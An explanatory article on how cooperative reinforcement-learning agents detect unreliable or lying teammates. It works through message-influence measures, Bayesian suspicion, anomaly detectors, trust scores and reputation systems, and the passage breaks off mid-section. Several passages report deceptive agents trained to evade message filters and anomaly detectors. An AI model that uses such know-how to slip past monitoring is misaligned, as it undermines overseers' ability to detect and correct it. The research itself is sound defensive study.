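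In this episode, the team managed two of the three achievements distinguished at the start of the report. Piston 3 did not depend on piston 2's messages, and the team bypassed piston 2 physically. Launching the ball makes sense because a ball in the air doesn't need the random piston to be at any particular height. The snapshots don't establish whether any agent detected that piston 2 was bad.

The local reward helps explain why the launch was worth learning. Piston 3 earns nothing when the ball is stuck against piston 2, but it earns a reward when the ball shoots off to the left. What was good for piston 3 therefore happened to be good for the team. A different task could require piston 3 to give up some of its reward to set up a pass to piston 1. Agents that learn only from local rewards would have no reason to make that pass, however well they had learned to ignore piston 2.

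Piston 1 is also next to the fraudulent piston, piston 2, and has honest piston 0 on its other side. If piston 1 too responded to piston 0 and not to piston 2, that would be a second case of the pattern in the same team. This would be a useful check because piston 1 receives the ball and so has a different job from piston 3.

A single episode can show that a strategy is possible but not how common it is. Finding that out would require counting how often the ball passes over piston 2 in the air across many episodes, and doing the same for teams trained with plain InfoPG and for teams with no fraudulent member.

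### How to measure what a message changes

"Stayed the same" and "became sharper" can be measured. Suppose piston 3 can go up, stay or go down, and piston 4 sends one of three equally likely messages. An experimenter freezes the game at one moment, keeps piston 3's view and piston 2's message fixed, and gives piston 3 each of piston 4's messages in turn. The table gives made-up probabilities for piston 3's next action.

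| Message from piston 4 | Up | Stay | Down | KL divergence from the average (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Going up" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| "Staying" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| "Going down" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Average over the three | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |

The first divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.33 nats. The mean of the three is 0.24 nats, which measures how much piston 3 depends on piston 4's message at this moment. The experimenter then fixes piston 4's message at "going up" and varies piston 2's message. If piston 3's probabilities stay at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the divergence is zero and piston 3 is ignoring piston 2's message, at least in this situation.

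Entropy alone would be a poor measure because it captures only how sharp a distribution is. When piston 4's message is "going up", the entropy of piston 3's action falls from 1.09 nats for the average distribution to 0.64. But if a message changed the probabilities from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, piston 3 would usually go down instead of up, and the entropy would stay the same. The KL divergence between those two distributions would be 1.46 nats.

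If piston 4's message has already made piston 3 almost certain to go up, no message from piston 2 can have much effect. A fair test of whether piston 3 ignores piston 2 also has to include moments when piston 4's message is unhelpful and piston 3 is undecided.

In the snapshots, Piston 3 forms its first guess and its revised guess from the same view of the game, so a change between them can't be due to both pistons seeing the same ball. Correlations between messages and actions over whole episodes don't rule this out. Lowe and colleagues showed how misleading such correlations can be by replacing every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, throughout training, so that no agent could learn anything from the messages it received. In the smallest game, the mutual information between an agent's original message and its own next move was still 0.198, against 0.202 when the messages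 got through. It fell to 0.028 when the agents used separate networks for messages and actions, so most of it was a by-product of sharing one network. InfoPG probably has a similar link, because an agent's message there is a draft of its own action.

If piston 2's messages are random and don't depend on what it sees, they have no common cause with its neighbours' actions. So if the messages predict piston 3's actions in a given situation, they must be influencing those actions, as in a randomised experiment. This inference wouldn't be safe for a network with fixed random weights, because its messages would be useless but would still vary with the position of the ball.

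### What to compare the message with

To tell whether a message changed an agent's action distribution, researchers need to compare it with the distribution without the message. The simplest of several options is to replace the message with zeros. Lowe and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from a drop in reward after such a change, because a neural network may fail on an unfamiliar input even if its usual messages contain nothing useful. They recommend that researchers who want to compare rewards with and without communication train agents from scratch in both conditions.

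A real message from another moment is a better substitute because it resembles what the receiver is used to. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) takes situations in which the sender emitted a particular message, replaces it with a shuffled one while holding the receiver's situation fixed, and measures the change in the probability of the receiver's action. The paper claims only a local effect in the game it studies and does not infer that the message has a meaning a person could read.

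Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied a fuller version of this test to language models that send each other internal lists of numbers instead of text, much as InfoPG agents do. On a set of school mathematics problems, adding messages lowered the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by only 1 percentage point. Messages the sender had produced for different problems lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, which was 5.17 points worse than messages for the right problem. Receiving a message therefore reduced accuracy, but the content of the right message nearly made up for the loss, so a test that only switched messages on and off would have missed both effects.

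They included one more substitute, a message that the receiver generated for itself with the same amount of computation. The piston experiment needs this control too. Between its first and revised guesses, piston 3 gets another pass through its network as well as its neighbours' messages, and the extra pass alone might sharpen the distribution. If replacing piston 4's guess with piston 3's own sharpened it just as much, the improvement could not be attributed to piston 4's message. The extra pass is unlikely to explain all of the sharpening, though, because the message from piston 2 left the distribution unchanged.

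Published values of these measures also need some care, because messages that have no effect may not score zero. Lowe and colleagues report an average causal influence of 1.408 for their smallest game, but the lowest value in their table, for messages that have no effect, is 1.386 (ln 4, because the agents had four messages). Only the excess of 0.022 is evidence that the agents responded to messages.

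All of these tests measure effects only one step ahead, but a launch takes many steps. A message at step 10 might change piston 3's position at step 25 without much affecting its next action. *Emergent Language* describes a version for longer periods, which takes the uncertainty about the receiver's action given its history and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when the history includes the messages. One could also restart the episode from step 10 with a different message from piston 4 and see whether the launch still happens.

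### A learned habit or detection?

Piston 2, the middle piston, behaved randomly throughout training. Each piston trains its own policy, and piston 3's left-hand neighbour was always piston 2, so policy gradients could have reduced the effect of messages from the left to almost zero. Piston 3 would then ignore piston 2 in every episode without using any evidence from that episode. This would work well on the training task, but it would not help if a different piston failed.

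An intermediate possibility is that piston 3's network learned to discount messages that look like an untrained piston's, since the numbers an untrained piston sends may look quite different from a trained one's. Piston 3 would then be reacting to something in the episode, but not to whether piston 2's actions match its messages. This would also work against an untrained piston in another position, but not against an agent that sent plausible messages and then did something else.

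One could separate these explanations after training, with the learned policies frozen:

- Replace piston 2 with a competent piston. If piston 3 has only a habit, it will go on ignoring its left-hand neighbour and lose whatever that neighbour could have contributed.
- Make piston 4 random instead. With a habit, piston 3 will keep following piston 4's messages. If it can detect a bad neighbour, its dependence on piston 4 should fall as the episode goes on.
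- Let piston 2 act at random but send messages recorded from an honest piston at other moments. These look normal, so an agent that only recognises odd-looking messages will start to trust them.

The second test is the most informative, particularly if piston 4 behaves well for the first 20 steps and then fails. A fixed habit can't make piston 3 depend less on piston 4 from that point. The timing of any drop would also show how much bad behaviour piston 3 had to see before it responded.

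None of this would show how the pistons would fare against a hostile piston 2. Such a piston could cooperate until the ball was close and then rise to block it, or send accurate messages until piston 3 depended on them.

### Is mutual information needed to explain the result?

The fraudulent condition compared three methods, all explained in terms of mutual information or influence between agents. It did not include an ordinary learner that communicates but wasn't designed around either idea. If such a learner also learned to ignore piston 2 and did as well as Adv. InfoPG, the mutual-information explanation would be unnecessary. This could well happen, since an ordinary policy gradient can be enough to teach an agent to ignore noise.

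A learner that cannot communicate would be an even more useful comparison, because piston 2's messages can't mislead it. Konan and colleagues already had one in NC-A2C, a standard actor-critic method that they included in the normal games. If NC-A2C had matched Adv. InfoPG in the fraudulent condition, the honest pistons' messages would have contributed little, and the result would be best described as Adv. InfoPG avoiding a handicap. If NC-A2C had done clearly worse, Adv. InfoPG must have kept the benefit of the good messages while discarding the bad ones. The snapshot of piston 3 responding to piston 4 suggests this second, more impressive result.

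An experimenter could also vary how much agents learn from failure by shrinking negative advantages, as Zhao and colleagues did. Reward in the fraudulent condition should then rise steadily as the agents learn more from bad outcomes. During these runs, the experimenter would repeatedly swap piston 2's messages and record how much piston 3's probabilities changed. If dependence on piston 2 falls before reward rises, that supports the idea that ignoring piston 2 causes the improvement. If reward rises first, the agents may have found the launch before they stopped relying on piston 2's messages.

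*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) includes this kind of measurement in training. Its method estimates how much each message affects the agents' behaviour, then uses those estimates and assumptions about how communication links fail to distinguish damaged messages from sound ones. The method addresses bad links rather than bad teammates, and a message from piston 2 could be worthless even if it arrived intact.

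### Did the pistons distrust piston 2, or was it just in the way?

The launch may have nothing to do with messages. For piston 3, a piston that moves at random is much like faulty machinery in the middle of the track, and learning to get the ball over it would be useful even if it sent no messages. The episode is therefore consistent with the team learning to distrust piston 2, but also with the team learning to throw the ball over a bump.

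Testing piston 2's messages and movements separately would help explain the launch. In one team, the middle piston could move well but send random messages. In another, it could move at random and send nothing. If the launch appears only in the second team, it is a response to the obstacle. In the first team, the other agents should ignore the messages and keep using the piston, because launching the ball over it would waste a competent teammate.

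It would also help to check whether all-honest teams launch the ball, since throwing it may just be a fast way to win at Pistonball. If so, the fraudulent piston changed the team's strategy less than the episode suggests.

These distinctions matter for the researchers' intended uses. According to AIhub's *New framework for cooperative bots aims to mimic high-performing human teams* (2022), they planned to move the system from simulation to real robots, such as a swarm of drones to help monitor and fight wildfires. In a swarm, a different drone may fail each day, and it may fail mid-flight, after the others have had good reason to rely on it.

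### A later test with a hidden bad agent

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, came close to running one of the tests above, though in other games. At most one agent is bad in any episode. It is chosen anew at the start of each episode, and the others aren't told which one it is. Learning to ignore one position is therefore of little use, because a good teammate will usually occupy it.

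The agents have an extra network that estimates, from what an agent has seen and done so far, which teammates are bad. The experiment compared the full method with a version that has no such estimate and an ideal version that is given the correct answer. The policies were then frozen, and every position was attacked in turn. The games were a small matrix game, a food-gathering task and a StarCraft II battle with four marines against three.

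Against an attacker trained to do as much damage as possible, agents that had to work out who was bad did about as well as those that were told, and much better than those with no estimate of who was bad. So agents can identify a bad teammate during an episode and use that information well. In one StarCraft battle where the agents had no such estimate, the bad marine advanced as if to help. Two damaged marines fell back, as they should when an ally is covering them, and a third that was nearly dead was left exposed and eliminated at once.

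Li and colleagues also tried teammates that act uniformly at random, the closest match to piston 2. Other disturbances included noisy observations and attackers trained against other methods. Averaged over all the disturbances, the full method beat the baselines by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in food-gathering and 25.45% in StarCraft. The advantage therefore extends beyond the kind of attacker the agents had trained against, although it is small in the two simpler games.

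The result does not show that the pistons detected anything, because the network that makes the estimates is trained on labels identifying the bad agent, while the pistons had only their rewards. The agents also judge their teammates by what they observe, not by messages, so the experiment doesn't measure whether any agent began ignoring messages. But the ideal version, in which piston 3 is told which neighbour is fraudulent, would be a valuable addition to the piston experiment. If this information doesn't raise the team's reward, then a failure to bypass that neighbour is a problem of skill, not trust.

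*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that work with unreliable teammates. An agent may fail to notice that something is wrong, fail to locate the bad exchange, misdiagnose it, or diagnose it correctly but fail to repair it. The final outcome looks the same in all four cases. The paper distinguishes them by giving the agent increasing help, without revealing the answer to the task, and recording how much help it needs before it begins to succeed.

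## How can agents detect an unreliable teammate during a task?

Always ignoring the same neighbour doesn't help an agent when a different teammate fails, so the agent also needs evidence from the current task. Most methods gather this evidence similarly. The agent predicts what a reliable teammate would do or say, compares the prediction with what happens, and adds up the differences until they are too large to be explained by chance.

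### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a reliable teammate departs from an observer's prediction in 20% of steps, perhaps because it can see something the observer can't. A teammate that picks at random among three actions departs from any prediction about 67% of the time. Before the task starts, the observer puts the chance that its teammate acts at random at 5%.

The odds that the teammate is random start at 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. By Bayes' rule, each departure multiplies these odds by 0.67/0.2, or 3.33, and each match multiplies them by 0.33/0.8, or 0.42. Five departures in five steps raise the odds to 0.053 × 3.33⁵ ≈ 21.7, a probability of 96%. Three departures and two matches raise them only to 0.34, a probability of 25%.

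| Departures in five steps | How often a sound teammate does this | How often a random one does | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 74% | 5% | under 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 33% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 13% | 96% |

A rule that flags any teammate with three or more departures in five steps catches 79% of random teammates and wrongly flags fewer than 6% of sound ones. But if 950 of 1,000 teammates are sound and 50 are random, the rule flags about 55 sound teammates and 40 random ones. When bad teammates are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than true ones, which is known as the base-rate problem. Requiring departures in all five steps nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses 87% of the random teammates.

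The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. If following a random teammate does four times as much harm as ignoring a sound one, the observer should stop relying on the teammate once suspicion passes 20%, and three departures are enough. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%.

Longer observation reduces both kinds of error but delays detection. An observer needs about 12 steps, on average, to raise its suspicion of a random teammate from 5% to 95%. If the teammate behaves soundly for 20 steps and then breaks, the observer needs about 30 steps after the failure, because the earlier good behaviour lowered its suspicion. An observer that expects teammates to break partway through a task should therefore limit how far a good record can lower its suspicion.

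### Comparing messages with one another

Agents that are close together see overlapping parts of the world, so their honest messages should partly agree. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) presents a filter based on this expected agreement. Each agent sends a compressed description of what it sees, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts how closely descriptions from two positions should resemble each other.

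The receiver then considers three explanations for each message. The sender may be telling the truth, in which case its message should fit its neighbours' messages as closely as their positions imply. It may be telling a plausible lie, describing a scene that could exist but is unrelated to its surroundings. Or it may be telling an implausible lie, which could be any message. The receiver calculates the probability that the sender is telling the truth, given all the messages received at that moment, and multiplies the message by this probability before combining it with the others.

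In the first test, six agents each saw a 9-by-9 patch of a 32-by-32 picture and had to decide whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. They were right 75.0% of the time when all of them were honest. One liar, trained to mislead the others but not to evade the filter, cut this to 50.2%, about as good as guessing, and the filter restored it to 75.2%. The filter reliably detected a sender that was merely faulty, but that sender did little damage, so accuracy was 74.2% without the filter and 74.6% with it. A simpler filter that checked only whether each message was plausible in itself gave the faulty sender an average weight of 0.948, so detecting the fault depended on comparing messages with one another.

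The filter also needs a limit on how many liars to consider. With two liars among eight agents, accuracy was 74.8% when the limit was two but 57.8% when it was one.

The second test measured the effect on a task that agents had learned through reinforcement learning. Six agents had to visit every free cell of a grid as quickly as possible, but one of them tried to cover as much as it could by itself. The table shows how much of the area the whole team had covered by step 58.

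| Team | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 71.9% | 70.4% |
| One liar unaware of the filter | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| One liar trained against the filter | 52.6% | 56.5% |

An honest team that did not communicate covered 45.9%, so a single liar eliminated all the benefit of communication. The filter restored most of that benefit. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall with the unaware liar to that agent's poor exploring. The figures support this explanation, since each honest agent covered nearly as much as it would have in an honest team. The last row is an early sign of the problem with deceivers that adapt.

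The filter reduces honest agents' influence only modestly. In the picture test, the researchers tuned it so that an honest sender's average weight was 0.9. A wrongly suspected agent loses influence only temporarily, because the receiver recalculates the weights at every step. A cruder filter, which took the median of the neighbours' messages, cut an all-honest team's coverage to 50.9% because it discarded most of the good information.

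However, an honest agent that reports something surprising can look like a plausible liar. If two agents are so far apart that their messages should have nothing in common, the filter can't distinguish the truth from a plausible lie because both lead to the same prediction. The filter works best on messages that overlap with what the receiver hears from others, which are also the messages the receiver needs least.

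### Comparing actions with a prediction

An agent can also watch what its teammates do. In 2023, Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a recurrent neural network, one with a memory of earlier steps, for every teammate. The network learned to predict the teammate's action distribution from the observer's own view, over 20,000 episodes in which everyone behaved normally. At each step, the observer calculates

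z = ln [p(action taken) / p(most probable action)]

The score z is zero if the teammate takes the action the network predicted as most likely, and negative otherwise. The observer averages z over recent steps or the whole episode, and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. The score divides by the highest probability the network assigned to any action, because a surprising action is stronger evidence when the network gave another action a high probability.

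*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) gives a five-step example that shows why the threshold is hard to choose. At each step, the observer assigns new probabilities to the other agent's three possible actions, and the actions it then sees had probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The average z for this sequence is −0.93, whereas a sound agent would be expected to average −0.29 with the same predictions. But the expected score at a single step ranges from −0.14 to −0.45, depending on how confident the prediction is, so a threshold that suits one situation may not suit another. The paper's solution is to generate actions from the predicted behaviour and check whether the real actions score unusually badly by comparison. Unlike the Bayesian calculation above, this doesn't require the observer to specify in advance what a bad teammate would do.

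Researchers in this field usually summarise accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Kazari and colleagues tested detection in two StarCraft II battles, a hunting game and a food-gathering game. When an attacker controlled one agent's actions and tried to minimise the team's reward, the AUC was at least 0.979 in all four. In the larger battle, where episodes lasted up to 150 steps, detection took fewer than 10 steps with almost no false alarms, or up to about 20 steps if the attack began partway through. Detection took longer relative to episode length in the hunting game, because a reliable agent might do almost anything in the first few steps.

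In the food-gathering task, the detector caught an attacker trained to avoid detection only about 20% of the time, even though that attacker did as much damage as an unrestrained one. The researchers suggest this may be because the agents' views overlap too little or because the task requires such exact cooperation that a small deviation can ruin it.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán's later method, in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), handles actions that vary continuously, such as how far a piston moves. The network predicts a bell curve for the action, and z becomes minus half the squared distance between the action and the curve's center, measured in standard deviations. If the predicted curve is right, z averages −0.5 for a one-dimensional action in every situation, so the expected score doesn't shift as it does in Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's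 example.

The observer then keeps a running total called a CUSUM (cumulative sum):

c ← max(0, c + (m − z)/σ − w)

Here m is the expected score, σ is its standard deviation and w is a small allowance for noise. For a piston, m is −0.5, σ is 0.71 and w was 0.05. A movement two standard deviations from the prediction has a z of −2 and adds about 2.1 to the total, while a perfectly predicted one subtracts about 0.8. The total can't fall below zero, so a teammate's earlier predictable behaviour can't hide a later failure. A second total detects behaviour that is suspiciously close to the prediction.

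One test used Pistonball with ten pistons. Unlike in the fraudulent-agent experiment, one piston began to act at random only after the team had finished training. The same test gave less even results in three other games: Multiwalker, where five two-legged robots carry a package; Tag, where three hunters chase a prey; and World Comm, where a team of four hunts an opponent that can hide.

| Game | Reward, all sound | Reward, one random member | AUC |
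|---|---|---|---|
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 202.1 | 0.997 |
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −75.6 | 0.995 |
| Tag | 101.8 | 68.1 | 0.843 |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 30.4 | 0.677 |

So a random piston's neighbours have enough information to identify it almost perfectly, at least if they have a network trained for the purpose.

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection, but the table doesn't fully support this. In World Comm, the random team member reduced the team's reward by 19%, about two-thirds of the loss caused by the most damaging attack in that game, yet the detector did only moderately better than guessing.

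Neither paper tests what the team should do after an alarm, so neither shows that detection raises reward. Both detectors also treat whatever the teammate did while the network was learning as healthy behaviour. If a healthy teammate later changes its behaviour, for example to compensate for a damaged one, its actions will differ from the prediction and may set off the alarm.

### Checking messages against actions

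A third approach compares what a teammate says with what it does. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) does this using theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. Each agent in effect works out what it would do if it had seen what its teammate claims to have seen.

The method requires all honest agents to have the same policy, or at least access to one another's policies. A sender transmits its observation, and the receiver runs its own policy on that observation to find the action an honest agent would take. The receiver then observes the sender's action and uses its critic to estimate how much worse that action is than the best one. If the difference is within a tolerance, the receiver treats the action as consistent with the message.

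Each agent gives every other agent a trust score, which starts at 1.0 (full trust) and serves as the probability of using that agent's messages. A consistent action raises the score by s times the share of steps so far that were consistent, and an inconsistent action lowers it by s times the share that were inconsistent. The experiment used a multiplier of 3.7. If that is the value of s, a first inconsistent action would subtract 1.85 at step 2, enough to reduce full trust to zero, but only 0.185 at step 20.

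The researchers tested the defence on the grid-covering task, with one self-interested agent and three cooperative ones. Judging by their coverage curves, the team earned more reward with the defence than without it, and about as much as with a message filter working under its ideal conditions. When the researchers made the self-interested agent send true messages, most of the damage disappeared, which confirms that its lies did more harm than its selfish movements.

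They then continued training the honest agents alongside the liar, and the honest agents changed how they encoded their messages. The filter, which was simpler than Mitchell and colleagues', had learned what normal messages looked like before the change, so it now rejected honest ones. The theory-of-mind defence kept working because it depended on whether actions matched messages, not on whether the messages looked familiar.

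Piazza and Behzadan describe their defence as "prone to distrust" because it wrongly distrusted honest agents more often than it trusted the liar. This may be partly because each honest agent had two honest teammates and only one liar to judge. The large early penalties probably contribute too, and accuracy improved as episodes went on. A wrongly distrusted agent can recover, because it keeps acting, its teammates keep watching, and consistent actions restore its score. But an honest agent that acts for a reason missing from its message, such as a damaged wheel, would still look like a liar.

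### Comparing an agent with the rest of the team

In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) tries to detect bad agents in a simulated grid of traffic lights, where each agent controls one intersection. The agents first learned which neighbours to rely on. After this training, Murimi corrupted 10%, 20% or 30% of the agents. Some stayed on one phase permanently, some received inverted queue counts or noisy sensor readings, and some coordinated to show the same phase as each other.

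The detector sorts traffic situations into eight types and draws a graph of how each light moves from one combination of situation and action to the next. A stuck light has a very simple graph. The detector also records the probabilities with which the communication system uses each link, and measures how far they are from their usual low level. An algorithm called Isolation Forest then repeatedly splits the lights into groups at random and gives a high suspicion score to those that end up alone after few splits. It therefore compares each light with the others rather than with a prediction for that light. The detector works on the record of a completed run, so it would have to be applied repeatedly to recent data to catch a fault while traffic was flowing.

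With 100 lights, 10% of them bad, the version that merges both kinds of evidence reached an AUC of 0.982 against stuck lights and against conspirators. Averaged over all attacks and all three proportions of bad lights, its AUC was 0.727 with 100 lights and 0.581 with 25. For noisy sensors, it was close to 0.5 on both grids. Using the communication evidence alone gave an AUC of 0.340 on the larger grid, worse than guessing, because it tended to rank honest lights as more suspicious than bad ones.

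Even the best results involve many false alarms. Murimi gave the detector the true proportion of bad lights, and it flagged that many. Its F1 score against stuck lights was 0.76. F1 combines the share of flagged lights that are bad with the share of bad lights that are flagged. These shares are equal when the number of flags matches the number of bad lights, so about a quarter of the flagged lights were working. A real operator wouldn't know the proportion, and a detector set to flag 10% would flag ten lights even if all 100 were working.

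Murimi also tried cutting the communication links to flagged lights. This did not meet the success criteria set in advance across all conditions, and in one condition with noisy sensors it did statistically significant harm. One likely reason is that the method detected noisy sensors so poorly that many cuts must have isolated honest lights. Cutting links also can't stop a stuck light from holding up traffic.

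In this design, an honest intersection with unusual traffic is at particular risk of being judged unreliable. A light beside a closed road, for example, may behave differently from all the others because its situation is different. Murimi notes a related problem with judging lights by reward, since congestion can spread from one intersection and lower the reward at the next.

### Honest agents with good reasons to be different

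The Bayesian example treated each departure as a separate piece of evidence, but real departures often share a cause. Suppose 2% of sound teammates are going around an obstacle that the observer can't see, so that every action they take departs from the prediction. Five departures in a row now raise the probability that the teammate is unreliable to only about 25%, not 96%, because an honest detour is a much likelier explanation than five separate coincidences. An observer that ignores this possibility will be confident that such teammates are unreliable, although most of them are sound.

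Agents can detect faulty teammates by continually updating their idea of normal behaviour. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, simulated 20 robots that describe one another by six yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has close neighbours and whether it is moving. An algorithm modelled on the immune system learns during the task which combinations of features are normal, so the swarm can adopt a new behaviour without every robot looking faulty. But because the swarm learns what is normal from its own members, it might also come to accept a fault that most of them share.

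The robots also vote before they reach a verdict, whereas Kazari and colleagues counted an alarm from any single observer. If nine observers each have a 1% chance of a false alarm in an episode, and their errors are independent, at least one will raise a false alarm in 8.6% of episodes. Requiring two alarms reduces this to 0.3%. But if the observers all see an honest teammate take a detour and none of them sees the obstacle it is avoiding, they will tend to make the same mistake, so voting helps much less. A report from an agent that can see the obstacle would help, but that agent may well be the one under suspicion.

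## Can agents learn from reward alone whom to trust?

The detectors described so far need a model of normal behaviour to compare a teammate with. Fung and colleagues tried to do without one. In their method, Reinforcement Learning-based Trusted Consensus (RLTC), each agent decides which neighbours to listen to, guided only by reward.

### Switching neighbours on and off

The agents are arranged on a square grid and exchange messages with their neighbours directly beside, above and below them. Each holds a value of 0 or 1, and the reliable agents should all end up with 1. The reliable agents usually start with 1, although in some experiments each has up to a 30% chance of starting with 0. The unreliable agents always hold 0 and send it to their neighbours, whatever messages they receive.

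An episode lasts 30 steps and begins with every reliable agent trusting all its neighbours. At each step, a reliable agent does the following:

1. It receives the values of the neighbours it currently trusts.
2. It picks one value at random from these and its own, and adopts it.
3. It switches its trust in one neighbour from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, or leaves its list unchanged.
4. It receives a reward of +1 if there is local agreement and −1 if there isn't.

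The agent's state, meaning everything its policy can take into account, is its current list of trusted neighbours. It learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new trust list, and the maximum is over the actions the agent could take next. Fung and colleagues set the step size α to 0.03 and the discount factor γ to 0.999. If all the entries start at zero and the agent earns +1 after switching off a neighbour, the entry for that switch rises to 0.03. The tables are small, with 80 entries for an agent that has four neighbours, because it has 16 possible trust lists and five possible actions.

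### Nine agents with a liar in the middle

Suppose nine agents form a three-by-three grid. The one in the centre is unreliable and always holds 0, while the other eight start with 1. An agent in the middle of a side hears from two corners and from the centre. If it trusts all three, it has a one in four chance of adopting 0 at the first step. The corner agents don't hear from the centre, but they soon pick up zeros from the sides. Since the centre never changes its value, the zeros spread. If all the agents keep trusting each other, on average only a quarter of the eight still hold 1 after 10 steps, and fewer than 2% do after 30.

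If all four side agents ignore the centre from the start, its zeros cannot spread and the eight outer agents stay at 1. But each agent learns separately. If only one side agent ignores the centre, zeros still reach that agent through the corners, so it may earn little reward for the right choice. It may even do better by ignoring the corners too, although they are honest, because an agent that trusts nobody keeps its starting value, which is correct in this example.

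### More success, but little trust

Fung and colleagues ran the experiment with 9 and 16 agents, of which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were reliable. They used 30 random seeds, each with 20,000 training episodes and then 2,000 evaluation episodes. They compared RLTC with two teams that did not learn. In "Trust All", every agent trusted all its neighbours. In "Oracle", the reliable agents knew from the start which neighbours were reliable and trusted only those.

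The trained agents held the right value more often than the Trust All agents did. They still did better when the unreliable agents sent 0 or 1 at random, which is closer to how the fraudulent piston behaves. They also did about as well on larger grids of up to 100 agents, with three-quarters of the agents reliable.

However, the trained agents trusted far fewer neighbours than the Oracle agents did. Reliable agents often preferred their own values to those of other reliable agents, and when one trusted another, the other often did not trust it back. Fung and colleagues attribute the lack of reciprocity to the decentralised design, in which each agent updates its list without knowing what the others are doing.

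The trust scores were also fairly inaccurate, and accuracy fell as the share of reliable agents rose from 25% to 75%, before recovering somewhat. Agents that simply trusted too little would show a similar fall. An agent that trusted 30% of its neighbours at random would judge 60% of all its neighbours correctly if 25% were reliable, but only 40% if 75% were.

Low trust does little harm in this task. When reliable agents copy at random from other reliable agents, their average chance of holding the right value stays where it began. If 80% start with the right value, an Oracle team averages 80% throughout, and so does a team in which nobody listens to anybody. Listening to reliable neighbours helps agents agree with one another, but doesn't make them more likely to agree on the right value. We therefore can't tell from the success rate whether a team has learned whom to trust or has mostly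 stopped listening.

Giving more of the reliable agents the wrong starting value reduced the success of both comparison teams but had little effect on the trained agents. This reported result is hard to explain because the trained agents choose whom to trust without seeing any values, so they have no obvious way to make up for a wrong start.

### A map of bad positions

The researchers placed the unreliable agents at random at the start of each of the 30 repetitions and kept them in the same positions for all 22,000 episodes. An agent whose left-hand neighbour was unreliable could therefore learn to switch off its left-hand neighbour. It could hardly learn anything more general, because its state contained no messages, so its policy could not distinguish a neighbour that had sent thirty zeros from one that had sent thirty ones.

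RLTC agents thus learn which positions to avoid rather than how to recognise a liar. The pistons in the fraudulent-agent experiment may have done the same. If the bad agents moved after training, each RLTC agent would keep switching off neighbours in the same positions, even if those neighbours were now honest. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a new bad agent in every episode.

An RLTC agent that kept receiving rewards and learning could correct its map, but only slowly. With a step size of 0.03, a table entry needs 23 updates to move halfway to a new target, even if the target stays fixed. Rudzītis and Chiumento's *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* contrasts RLTC, which builds trust into training, with filters that engineers can add to a finished policy.

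### Scores that count good and bad acts

An explicit trust score can follow a peer wherever it goes, because it depends on what the peer has done. It also doesn't need a reward. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, derived a simple score from statistics. Assume that a peer acts well with some fixed but unknown probability, and that every value of this probability is equally likely beforehand. After a number of trials, the expected value of the probability is

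trust = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

A stranger starts at 1/2, and a peer with seven good acts and one bad one scores 8/10. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how likely each value of the unknown probability is.

Now suppose a peer acts well ten times and then breaks. The good acts raise its score to 11/12, or 0.92. The first three bad acts lower it to 0.85, 0.79 and 0.73, and after ten it is still 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, the observer would keep relying on the peer until the 16th bad act. A longer good record delays the response further. In an example from Jøsang and Ismail, 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones leave a peer with a neutral rating.

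The delay comes from assuming a fixed probability, which makes an old act as informative as a new one. ElSalamouny (2009) calls this a static model. Jøsang and Ismail therefore added a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the observer multiplies its old counts before adding each new report. With a factor of 0.9, the peer in their example drops below neutral at the seventh bad report. But forgetting also keeps the observer from becoming very confident. Even a peer that never fails can't score above 0.92, or above 2/3 with a factor of 0, where only the last report counts.

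Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, used an exponentially weighted score for self-driving vehicles that have to merge with other traffic:

T ← (1 − α) · T + α · δ

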